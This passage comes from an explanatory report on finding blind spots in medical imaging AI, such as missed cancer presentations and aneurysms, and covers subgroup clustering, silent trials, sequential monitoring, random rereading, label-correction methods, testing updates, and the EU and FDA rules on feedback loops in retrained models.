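| Abnormal limb: degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

For collapsed lungs, the clusters separated treated patients from untreated ones well enough for a radiologist to see the difference. They did not help with limb X-rays, where the model's real weakness was degenerative disease. Both of the chosen clusters contained few of these cases, so most of them were probably in clusters that the procedure had not chosen.

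This method can fail, especially for faint cancers, when a network misses a presentation because it hasn't learned the features that distinguish it. The missed cancers then won't lie together in the network's feature space. The method also requires clusters of over 100, so if a presentation makes up 5% of cancers, a test set needs more than 2,000 cancers before that presentation alone could fill one.

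To avoid relying only on the tested network's features, Bissoto and colleagues adapted an existing method called DOMINO. It describes each image using CLIP, a separate model trained on general pictures and captions. DOMINO then combines this description with the tested network's prediction to sort the images into groups, in this case 15. The researchers tried it on chest X-rays, where the network had to recognise an enlarged heart, and on photographs of skin lesions.

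The researchers began with a test with a known answer. They added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, and made both more common in patients with an enlarged heart. They treated the lines as a recorded trait and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing images with and without lines missed most of the damage the tag caused. The groups the algorithm formed automatically captured it, although the algorithm had no labels for either mark.

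On 22,281 unaltered chest X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups in which the network was right less than 60% of the time, compared with about 90% in most groups. None of the 20 traits recorded for these patients, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed a gap that large. But the groups did not match those traits well, so a radiologist would still have to work out what their members had in common. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images made little difference.

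These gaps need careful interpretation because the tested network's predictions helped to form the groups. A group may consist largely of images that the network flagged, and in a dataset with few cancers most of those will be false alarms. This may explain why the network was right only 5% of the time in the skin-lesion group mentioned earlier. Missed cancers, by contrast, receive low scores, so they are likely to be grouped with healthy images that also scored low. Because cancers are rare, missing every cancer in such a group would barely lower the network's accuracy there. Comparing sensitivity between groups, or clustering only the confirmed cancers, is therefore a better way to search for missed cancers.

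### Guessing the missing traits

An automatic group is more useful if a doctor can tell what defines it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, propose a method called CAPRA, short for Calibrated Proxy-Axis Risk Auditing, for hospitals whose records lack traits such as age, type of camera or image quality. The developers choose the traits they want to examine and train a network to guess each one from the image. They then use a small set of images with recorded traits to find out how reliable the guesses are, and adjust the probabilities to match. Finally, they compare the diagnostic model's performance across the guessed groups and give most weight to traits that the network can guess reliably and that are linked to errors:

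weight of a trait ∝ reliability of the guesses × gap in performance between its groups

The researchers tested CAPRA on retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease, images of skin lesions, and chest X-rays. The trait with the largest gap between the best and worst groups was age for retinal photographs (18.2 percentage points) and part of the body for skin lesions (50.3 points). A hospital therefore can't apply the list of weak groups from one kind of image to another.

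CAPRA's guesses can be wrong about the size of a gap. The researchers also compared groups based on recorded traits with groups based on the guesses, using a different measure of the gap:

| Images | Agreement with the recorded trait | Gap with recorded traits | Gap with CAPRA's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
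| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

In two datasets, the guessed groups made the gap look much larger than it was, and for skin lesions they made it look about two-thirds smaller. A gap that CAPRA finds is a good reason to record the real trait for more patients, but the estimate of its size is unreliable until then.

Developers can also use the guessed groups to retrain a model. Li and colleagues used them with five existing training methods designed to improve performance on weak groups. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, but average performance fell in four. For skin lesions, the best combination still reached only 49.4% accuracy in the worst group. The researchers ran one external test, on retinal photographs from handheld cameras, and say the method needs testing at more hospitals.

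Nobody has reported using CAPRA on mammograms. A developer could choose presentation as one of the traits and have radiologists label a small set of cancers as masses, calcifications or distortions. But CAPRA would have to recognise a distortion to group that cancer correctly, and a network that predicts presentation may struggle with the same faint images as the diagnostic model. Like advance labelling, CAPRA searches only the traits that somebody has chosen.

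### Silent trials and disagreements

All these methods can run on old images. A silent trial shows how a model performs on a hospital's current patients, though not how it would affect later records. Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, ran one on software from the company Aidoc that looks for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened artery walls. The results appeared in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, and Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) presents them as evidence for using the software alongside radiologists.

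According to Russo, in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, the software processed 3,856 CT scans of the brain's blood vessels while radiologists read them as usual without seeing its alerts. Specialist neuroradiologists then reviewed the scans on which the two disagreed. They confirmed 55 aneurysms that were missing from the radiologists' reports, and radiologists had found 30 that the software had missed. The published percentages imply the remaining counts, if each scan had at most one finding:

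| Northwell scans | Radiologist reported an aneurysm | Radiologist reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 110, accepted as real | 55 real, 46 false alarms |
| Software did not flag it | 30 real, 11 false alarms | 3,604, accepted as healthy |

Adding the software's 55 aneurysms to the radiologists' 140 would have raised detection by 39%. The 30 that the software missed are more important for finding a blind spot, because reviewers could sort them by size, shape and position and check whether one kind was unusually common. In the trial, the software helped more with inpatients, where it found 18 additional aneurysms with seven false alarms, than with outpatients, where it found only four and raised more than four false alarms.

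If the radiologists and the software shared a weakness, the aneurysms they both missed would be in the lower right cell. Neither reported an aneurysm on those 3,604 scans, so the specialists had no disagreement to review. The reported sensitivities, 84.6% for the software and 71.8% for the radiologists, are shares of the 195 aneurysms that at least one of them found.

Statisticians can estimate the size of the hidden group if they assume that the software and the radiologists miss aneurysms independently. The software found 110 of the 140 aneurysms that radiologists reported, or 79%. If it also found 79% of those that radiologists missed, its 55 additional aneurysms came from a total of 70, so both missed 15. In general:

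missed by both = (found only by software × found only by radiologists) / found by both

If the software and the radiologists both missed another 15 aneurysms, the software's sensitivity would be 79% and the radiologists' 67%. These figures are probably still too high. Small or faint aneurysms are likely to be hard for both to detect, so the number missed by both is probably larger than 15.

The estimate can fail badly for a blind spot. In the earlier invented example, 50 cancers had a rare presentation. Radiologists and the model both found 15 of them, radiologists alone found 10, the model alone found five, and neither found the other 20. A silent trial would bring the known total to 30, and the formula would estimate that both had missed about three more, not 20. Because the model found 20 of the 30 known cancers, its sensitivity would appear to be 67% when it was really 40%. Reviewing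 disagreements would raise the model's apparent sensitivity from 60% in the ordinary records, because every cancer the review added was one that the model had found.

Someone else has to look at images that nobody flagged to count the cases that both the software and the original readers missed. *Worthwhile or Not?*, a study of aneurysms on routine MRI scans of the head, compared the software and the original reports with a reference reading by neuroradiologists. Thirty-five findings had one of the two highest scores on the readers' scale. The software detected 32 of them, and the original reports mentioned four. Two appeared in neither, so a review limited to disagreements would not have found them. A third reading may also miss a shared blind spot if the additional readers find that kind of lesion hard to see.

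### Monitoring after installation

Once the software is in routine use, a hospital can keep testing whether the incoming images have changed since validation, or whether the model's performance has fallen. It needs separate tests for these because a new scanner may change the images without harming performance, and the model may perform poorly on a small group while the images as a whole look the same. Monitoring is statistically valid if the hospital knows in advance how often it will raise a false alarm.

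Repeating an ordinary test causes trouble. If staff test every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 93% chance of at least one in a year, even if nothing is wrong. A sequential test avoids this by adding up the evidence as cases arrive. Suppose a programme wants to know whether its model finds 92% of cancers with a certain presentation or only 40%. The evidence for the lower figure is:

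evidence = (0.60/0.08)^misses × (0.40/0.92)^detections

The evidence score starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 7.5, because a miss is 7.5 times as likely if the model finds only 40% of the cancers as it is if the model finds 92%. Each detection multiplies the score by 0.43. Staff raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the model does find 92%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often staff check it.

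If the labels are complete and correct, a model that found 40% of these cancers would trigger the alarm after about four of them on average. If nobody had recorded how the cancers looked, the programme could test only whether overall sensitivity was 89.4% instead of 92%. That would take about 700 cancers, more than a year's worth in the invented programme of 100,000 women. Recording how the cancers look therefore helps monitoring even more than it helps a single validation test.

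Detected cancers enter the records within weeks, but missed ones may take years, and this delay weakens the test. If staff count cases as they arrive, they see mostly detections at first, and the evidence of a blind spot weakens. They should instead wait until follow-up has ended for everyone screened in a given period, then count all the cancers found in that group together. Waiting makes the test fairer but delays any warning.

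Waiting for more cases doesn't help if nobody traces the misses. When every miss is traced, the evidence against the model with 40% sensitivity typically grows by a factor of 2.4 with each cancer. When only 30% of misses are traced, it grows by a factor of about 1.05 with each recorded cancer. When none are traced, every recorded cancer is a detection, and each one cuts the evidence that something is wrong by more than half. The test's guarantee about false alarms still holds, but it doesn't cover failures to detect a blind spot.

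Without new labels, a hospital can still compare recent images or scores with those from validation. This can reveal a new scanner or a processing fault, but it may not reveal a change in the mix of cancers. If the rare presentation became twice as common in the invented programme, only 30 more mammograms out of 100,000 would show it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests designed to spot unusual images missed harmful changes in the mix of subgroups. Comparison with the original validation data cannot reveal a blind spot that was present from the start, because nothing has changed.

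The version of DOMINO that Bissoto and colleagues used can sort new images into groups without knowing the diagnoses, so a hospital could watch whether a group with known problems was growing. To measure sensitivity in that group, the hospital would still need to know which patients had cancer.

A hospital can also estimate sensitivity from the model's scores, if they are well calibrated. Among 1,000 mammograms that each score 0.05, for example, it should expect 50 cancers, even if every score is below the threshold for recall. Dividing the sum of the scores above the threshold by the sum of all scores gives an estimate of sensitivity. But calibration depends on earlier labels. If some cancers were labeled healthy, as in the earlier retraining example, the scores would be too low and the hospital would expect too few cancers.

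### Where the correct label comes from

The Adelaide audit worked partly because the researchers used more than X-ray reports to decide who had a fracture. The test cases came from a larger set of 640 fractures, and surgeons had operated on 91% of them. The researchers also checked CT and MRI scans and followed patients for at least six months, so a fracture that did not show on the first X-ray could still be included and labelled correctly.

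Screening records often lack this kind of evidence. If a tumour is labelled healthy, the radiologist listing subclasses has no cancer to classify, and the person reviewing errors won't see it among them. Clustering places it with the healthy images, and a sequential test doesn't count it. None of these methods can expose a blind spot unless something else has revealed some of the missed cancers, such as an MRI scan, a lump or a later diagnosis traced back to the original mammogram.

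## How can outcome data be used without reinforcing the error?

To retrain a model safely, developers need labels that don't depend on the model's score. A programme can get closer to this by linking its records to a cancer registry, following women for longer, correcting the labels on earlier images, and having radiologists read some of the examinations that scored low.

### Diagnoses that do not depend on the score

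A programme links its files to a registry by matching each woman it screened to the registry's list of cancers, whichever hospital diagnosed them. A woman who feels a lump can see a doctor whatever score her last mammogram received, so her diagnosis is largely independent of the model, although she may wait if her screening result was normal. A registry entry may not include how the tumour looked on the mammogram. If it doesn't, a radiologist has to review the images and record this before developers can check for a blind spot.

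Longer follow-up can add the many cancers found at the next screen. But if the same model scores the next round of images and no radiologist reads the low-scoring ones, the model may miss the same tumour twice, and the extra years will add mostly cancers that cause symptoms. Radiologists can prevent this by reading that round without seeing the scores. Waiting also makes the training data older. With 39 months of follow-up, the newest usable images are more than three years old and may come from scanners the programme has since replaced.

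Once a cancer appears, radiologists can return to the earlier mammogram, as in the London study, and correct its label if they can see the tumour. These images are especially useful for training because they show what the model missed. It is safer to leave out doubtful cases than to force them into either category. Reviewers who know where the tumour later grew tend to see signs of it, so a careful programme mixes these images with those of healthy women and doesn't tell the reviewers which are which.

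How much this helps depends on the share of missed cancers that are traced. In the earlier retraining example, the blind spot got worse unless that share was at least 29%.

### Rereading a random sample

All the methods so far involve waiting until a cancer becomes evident. A programme can find some missed cancers sooner by having radiologists read a random sample of low-scoring examinations without knowing the scores.

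Suppose that software rules out cancer in 70,000 examinations, and that radiologists reread 5,000 of them and find three cancers. (These numbers are invented.) Each examination in the sample stands for 14 in the whole group, so the estimate is:

missed cancers = 3 × 70,000/5,000 = 42

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three cancers. Finding three would be plausible if samples of this size contained as few as 0.6 cancers on average, or as many as 8.8. Multiplying those limits by 14 gives a 95% range of about 9 to 123 missed cancers. The next table shows what happens if radiologists read more examinations and keep finding cancers at the same rate.

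| Examinations reread | Cancers found | Estimated total missed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | 42 | 9 to 123 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 42 | 15 to 91 |
| 20,000 | 12 | 42 | 22 to 73 |
| 70,000 | 42 | 42 | no sampling error |

Reading four times as many scans cuts the width of the range by a little more than half. Only reading every scan removes the sampling error, but that would give up the labour the software was meant to save. The extra reading also burdens the women who are recalled. If radiologists recalled 2% of the 5,000, 100 women would have further tests so that three could have their cancers treated earlier.

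A random sample may also miss a blind spot entirely. Suppose 12 of the 42 missed cancers share a rare presentation, roughly the proportion in the earlier invented example. A sample of 5,000 has a 41% chance of containing none of them. The programme could improve its chances by rereading a larger share of any group it already suspects the model of missing cancers in, provided it still samples the rest.

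Radiologists who reread mammograms can't find cancers that the images don't show, and they will overlook some visible ones. If they catch only half of the visible cancers the software missed, the best estimate of the visible total rises from 42 to 84. Finding the invisible cancers requires another test, such as an MRI scan, or a later diagnosis. The overlooked cancers are the more serious problem for retraining, because labelling an image "healthy" does little harm when it shows no tumour. But the women with invisible cancers still have the disease, so a screening programme has to count them to measure its true sensitivity.

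Radiologists may also lose concentration when only one examination in 1,700 shows a cancer. Mixing the sample into their ordinary work, without marking the rereads, should help them concentrate and keeps them from guessing that the software gave a low score.

Rereading 5,000 examinations is much more useful for measuring the problem than for correcting the labels. It covers only one in 14 low-scoring examinations, so even a perfect reader would find only about 7% of the visible missed cancers. In the earlier retraining example, where 30% of misses were traced, finding these cancers would raise that share to 35% and the model's eventual sensitivity to the rare presentation from 41% to 45%.

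### Weighting the patients who were tested

Statisticians can make fuller use of the cancers that do come to light. If doctors verify some kinds of patient less often than others, each verified patient of that kind should count for more:

weight = 1 / chance of verification

Corbin and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting to recover the true performance of their simulated model. Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 women with a rare form of cancer, and doctors verify 90% of the flagged cancers and 10% of the 60 it missed.

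| Invented example | Cancers | Verified | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 40 | 36 | 1.11 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 6 | 10 | 60 |

The verified cases alone suggest a sensitivity of 36/42, or 86%. After weighting, the estimate is 40/100, which is correct.

Real data would seldom give exactly six verified cancers in the second row. If doctors happened to verify three, the weighted sensitivity would be 57%, and if they verified nine, it would be 31%. When the chance of verification is smaller, each verified case gets more weight and the result is less stable.

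Weighting also assumes that tested and untested patients with the same recorded details are equally likely to have the disease, which is often untrue. Suppose doctors test 10% of the women the model didn't flag, but choose them partly because of lumps that nobody recorded. They might find 30 of the 60 missed cancers. An analyst who knew only the 10% testing rate would multiply 30 by 10, estimate that the model had missed 300 cancers, and put its sensitivity at 12%. The heart study had the same problem.

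The method fails completely for a group that doctors never test, because the group has no verified cases to weight and the weight would be 1/0. If the analyst leaves the group out, the result applies only to the other patients. A rule that radiologists don't read low-scoring examinations comes close to creating such a group.

Random rereading avoids both problems. The programme sets the chance of a reread, so it knows that the weight is 14, and hidden symptoms don't affect who is in the sample. The results still depend on what the rereaders can see.

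### Inferring the missing labels

Another approach is to estimate each untested patient's diagnosis and train on the estimate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) introduces a method for this called Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). It is for data in which doctors test some groups less often than others and untested patients are recorded as healthy.

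The method trains two models. One learns to predict disease from the patients whom doctors tested. The other learns to predict, for every patient, the chance that doctors would order a test. DCEM then repeats two steps until the results settle:

- It gives each tested patient their real result and each untested patient the first model's estimated probability of disease.
- It retrains the disease model on these labels, with a penalty that keeps its predictions consistent with the way the records arose.

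The penalty follows from a simple observation. A positive result can appear in the records only if a patient has the disease and a doctor tests for it, so:

chance of a recorded positive = chance of disease × chance of a test

The absence of a positive result lowers a patient's estimated risk more if doctors usually test similar patients than if they rarely do. For an untested patient with an estimated risk of 0.30, minimising the training loss for that patient alone lowers the estimate to about 0.24 if doctors test nine-tenths of similar patients, and to 0.27 if they test half. If they test none, the estimate stays at 0.30.

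Chang and Wiens first tried DCEM on simulated patients, a quarter of whom were tested for the disease. A model that treated untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657 across different versions of the simulated disease. DCEM's median was 0.787, and a model trained only on the tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815. But that model's AUC fell to 0.623 in the worst version, compared with 0.768 for DCEM. DCEM also had the smallest median difference in performance between the two patient groups.

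They then used records of 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood test for infection. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as correct labels and hid some of them according to invented testing policies. In the main comparison, DCEM had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next-best method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the labels. DCEM therefore closed most of the gap between those two, although none of these models predicted sepsis well.

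The method has not solved the problem for screening. It assumes that the recorded data capture everything that affects both testing and disease, so unrecorded lumps would cause it to make errors too. In the simulations, every method did poorly at reducing the gap between groups when testing was rare, and testing is very rare among women with low scores. The experiments also used short lists of patient measurements instead of images.

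For blind spots, DCEM's most worrying behaviour is in groups that nobody tests. The penalty has no effect there, and Chang and Wiens acknowledge that DCEM cannot learn from such patients. It labels them with the disease model's own estimate. If the model scores faint distortions low because it has never learned to recognise them, DCEM will fill in a low probability of cancer and train the next version of the model on that.

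### Checking an update before using it

To decide whether to trust a label, developers need to know how it arose. For every examination, the programme should store the software's version, score and marks, and the threshold in use. It should also record whether a radiologist saw the output before deciding, and what led to the diagnosis. Developers can then separate cancers found independently of the software from those whose detection depended on a high score, and trace a missed cancer to the version that missed it.

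Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues (2020), in *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML*, proposed collecting some of this data during radiologists' ordinary work. They worked for Philips, which sells imaging systems. In their design, the reporting software links a radiologist's words to places on the image, and a central system records every change to the model in an audit trail. They note that experts can give feedback with or without seeing the AI's output, but only feedback given without seeing it is independent of the AI's score.

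Correct labels don't guarantee a good update. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) examined those risks using data from 496 people under 20 who had type 1 diabetes. The model predicted in which weeks patients would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. The researchers split each of four datasets into six periods and compared four ways of updating the model. They also measured how much the model's sensitivity differed between groups, such as boys and girls or older and younger patients.

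| Training data for each update | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by carer's education | Gap by household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 21 points | 16 points | 25 points | 19 points |
| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 points | 17 points | 20 points | 19 points |
| Random subset of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 points | 13 points | 15 points | 17 points |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 points | 12 points | 17 points | 17 points |

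Retraining on the latest period alone barely improved the AUC. The random subset did as well as the full history, though it was only about the size of one average period, which suggests that covering different periods mattered more than the number of records. Bilionis and colleagues write that using only the latest period consistently widened the gaps between groups, but in their averages the gap by sex was smallest under that policy.

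Predictions for individual patients also changed in ways the averages didn't show. From one version to the next, up to 7% of predictions flipped from high risk to low or the reverse. By the researchers' measure, 4.2% of older patients had unstable predictions, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. The labels came from glucose sensors, which record an episode whatever the model predicted. The study therefore shows that an update can change which patients get wrong predictions even when the labels don't depend on the model, but it doesn't test a feedback loop.

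Bilionis and colleagues tested each version of the model on the next period's patients, as a hospital would, and on a fixed tenth of the patients, whom they had kept out of training. Testing on the same patients every time shows whether the model has changed or the cases have become harder.

For cancer software, the fixed set should have labels that no version of the model has influenced. It should also have enough cancers of each rare presentation to measure separately, which is about 92 for a margin of 10 percentage points, according to the earlier calculations. Because rare forms will be over-represented, developers have to weight the results to get an overall sensitivity. They should also keep the set out of development, since choosing between versions by their scores on it gradually turns it into training data. The set will become outdated as new scanners come into use, so developers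 need to add new cases while keeping the old ones for comparison.

Running the old and new versions on the same cancers makes a loss much easier to detect. Suppose they each examine 100 cancers with a rare presentation:

| Invented example | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 30 | 14 |
| Old version misses it | 4 | 52 |

Sensitivity falls from 44% to 34%. Both versions were tested on the same 100 cancers, so only the 18 on which they disagree matter. A split as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the figures came from two separate sets of 100 cancers, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). A radiologist can also check whether the 14 newly missed cancers share a feature, using the methods described earlier for finding weak subgroups. Developers should decide before the test how large a loss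 of sensitivity in any one presentation would stop the release. Otherwise, they may be tempted to accept the loss because the average improved.

If the new version fails, they can keep the old one. In the diabetes study, the model that was never updated usually did worse than those retrained on past data, but it wasn't the worst in every dataset and period. In the intensive-care simulations by Adam and colleagues, not updating was also better in some cases.

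*A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several changes smaller than full retraining. The simplest adjusts a model's overall level of predicted risk to match a new population. This leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't teach the model to overlook a new kind of cancer. But if the records understate how common cancer is, the adjustment lowers every score while the threshold stays the same, which can cause the model to miss cancers.

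Developers have often left these decisions for later. Otokiti and colleagues reviewed 390 studies of clinical models published between March 2020 and December 2021, and only 9% mentioned plans or methods for updating the model. This is weak evidence about products on sale, because 98% of the models were still in research.

### The European rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that address feedback loops by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market" must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any loop that remains.

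It is unclear whether this covers the usual way of updating cancer software. A product that adjusts itself after every case clearly continues to learn, but many developers sell a fixed version, retrain it in-house and release the result as an update. The labels can be corrupted in the same way, but a company could argue that no single version learned anything after it went on sale.

Other parts of Article 15 may still apply to such a product, including the requirements that high-risk systems perform consistently throughout their life and be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a change in the data that can make a model less reliable, so feedback loops fall within the technical meaning of robustness. Companies must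 also state their product's accuracy in its instructions. But Article 15 doesn't prescribe a method for preventing loops, and it doesn't mention rereading low-scoring cases, following patients for a set time or reporting sensitivity by presentation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies these duties to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The date had been 2 August 2027, according to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing. An earlier proposal would have left these devices mainly to the EU's medical device laws, but the final text kept them under the AI rules as well.

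The new regulation could still weaken the duty on feedback loops. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where it will limit certain requirements, including those in Article 15, because other product laws protect people at least as well. Software on the market before August 2028 will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining the same network on new records is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, and these may include software used by public screening programmes.

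The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for bias. Under strict conditions, hospitals and other users of high-risk AI may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and the text specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This permission does not oblige them to look for bias. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring products after sale, with an optional template for companies.

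### The American approach to planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies seek approval for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. Plans are optional. The FDA finalised its guidance on them in December 2024, and that guidance is not binding.

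A plan commits a company to a test before it knows the result, which helps protect it from accepting a worse model. But the plan may not prevent a feedback loop, because a new version could pass every test if the test records contain the same kinds of wrong label as the training records.

Monitoring after approval is less settled. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged companies to plan how they would track a device's performance in use, and that September it asked the public how best to measure that performance. Neither document requires anyone to trace missed cancers. Few approved AI devices have any reported retraining after release, as Bilionis and colleagues note, so there is also little experience to learn from so far.
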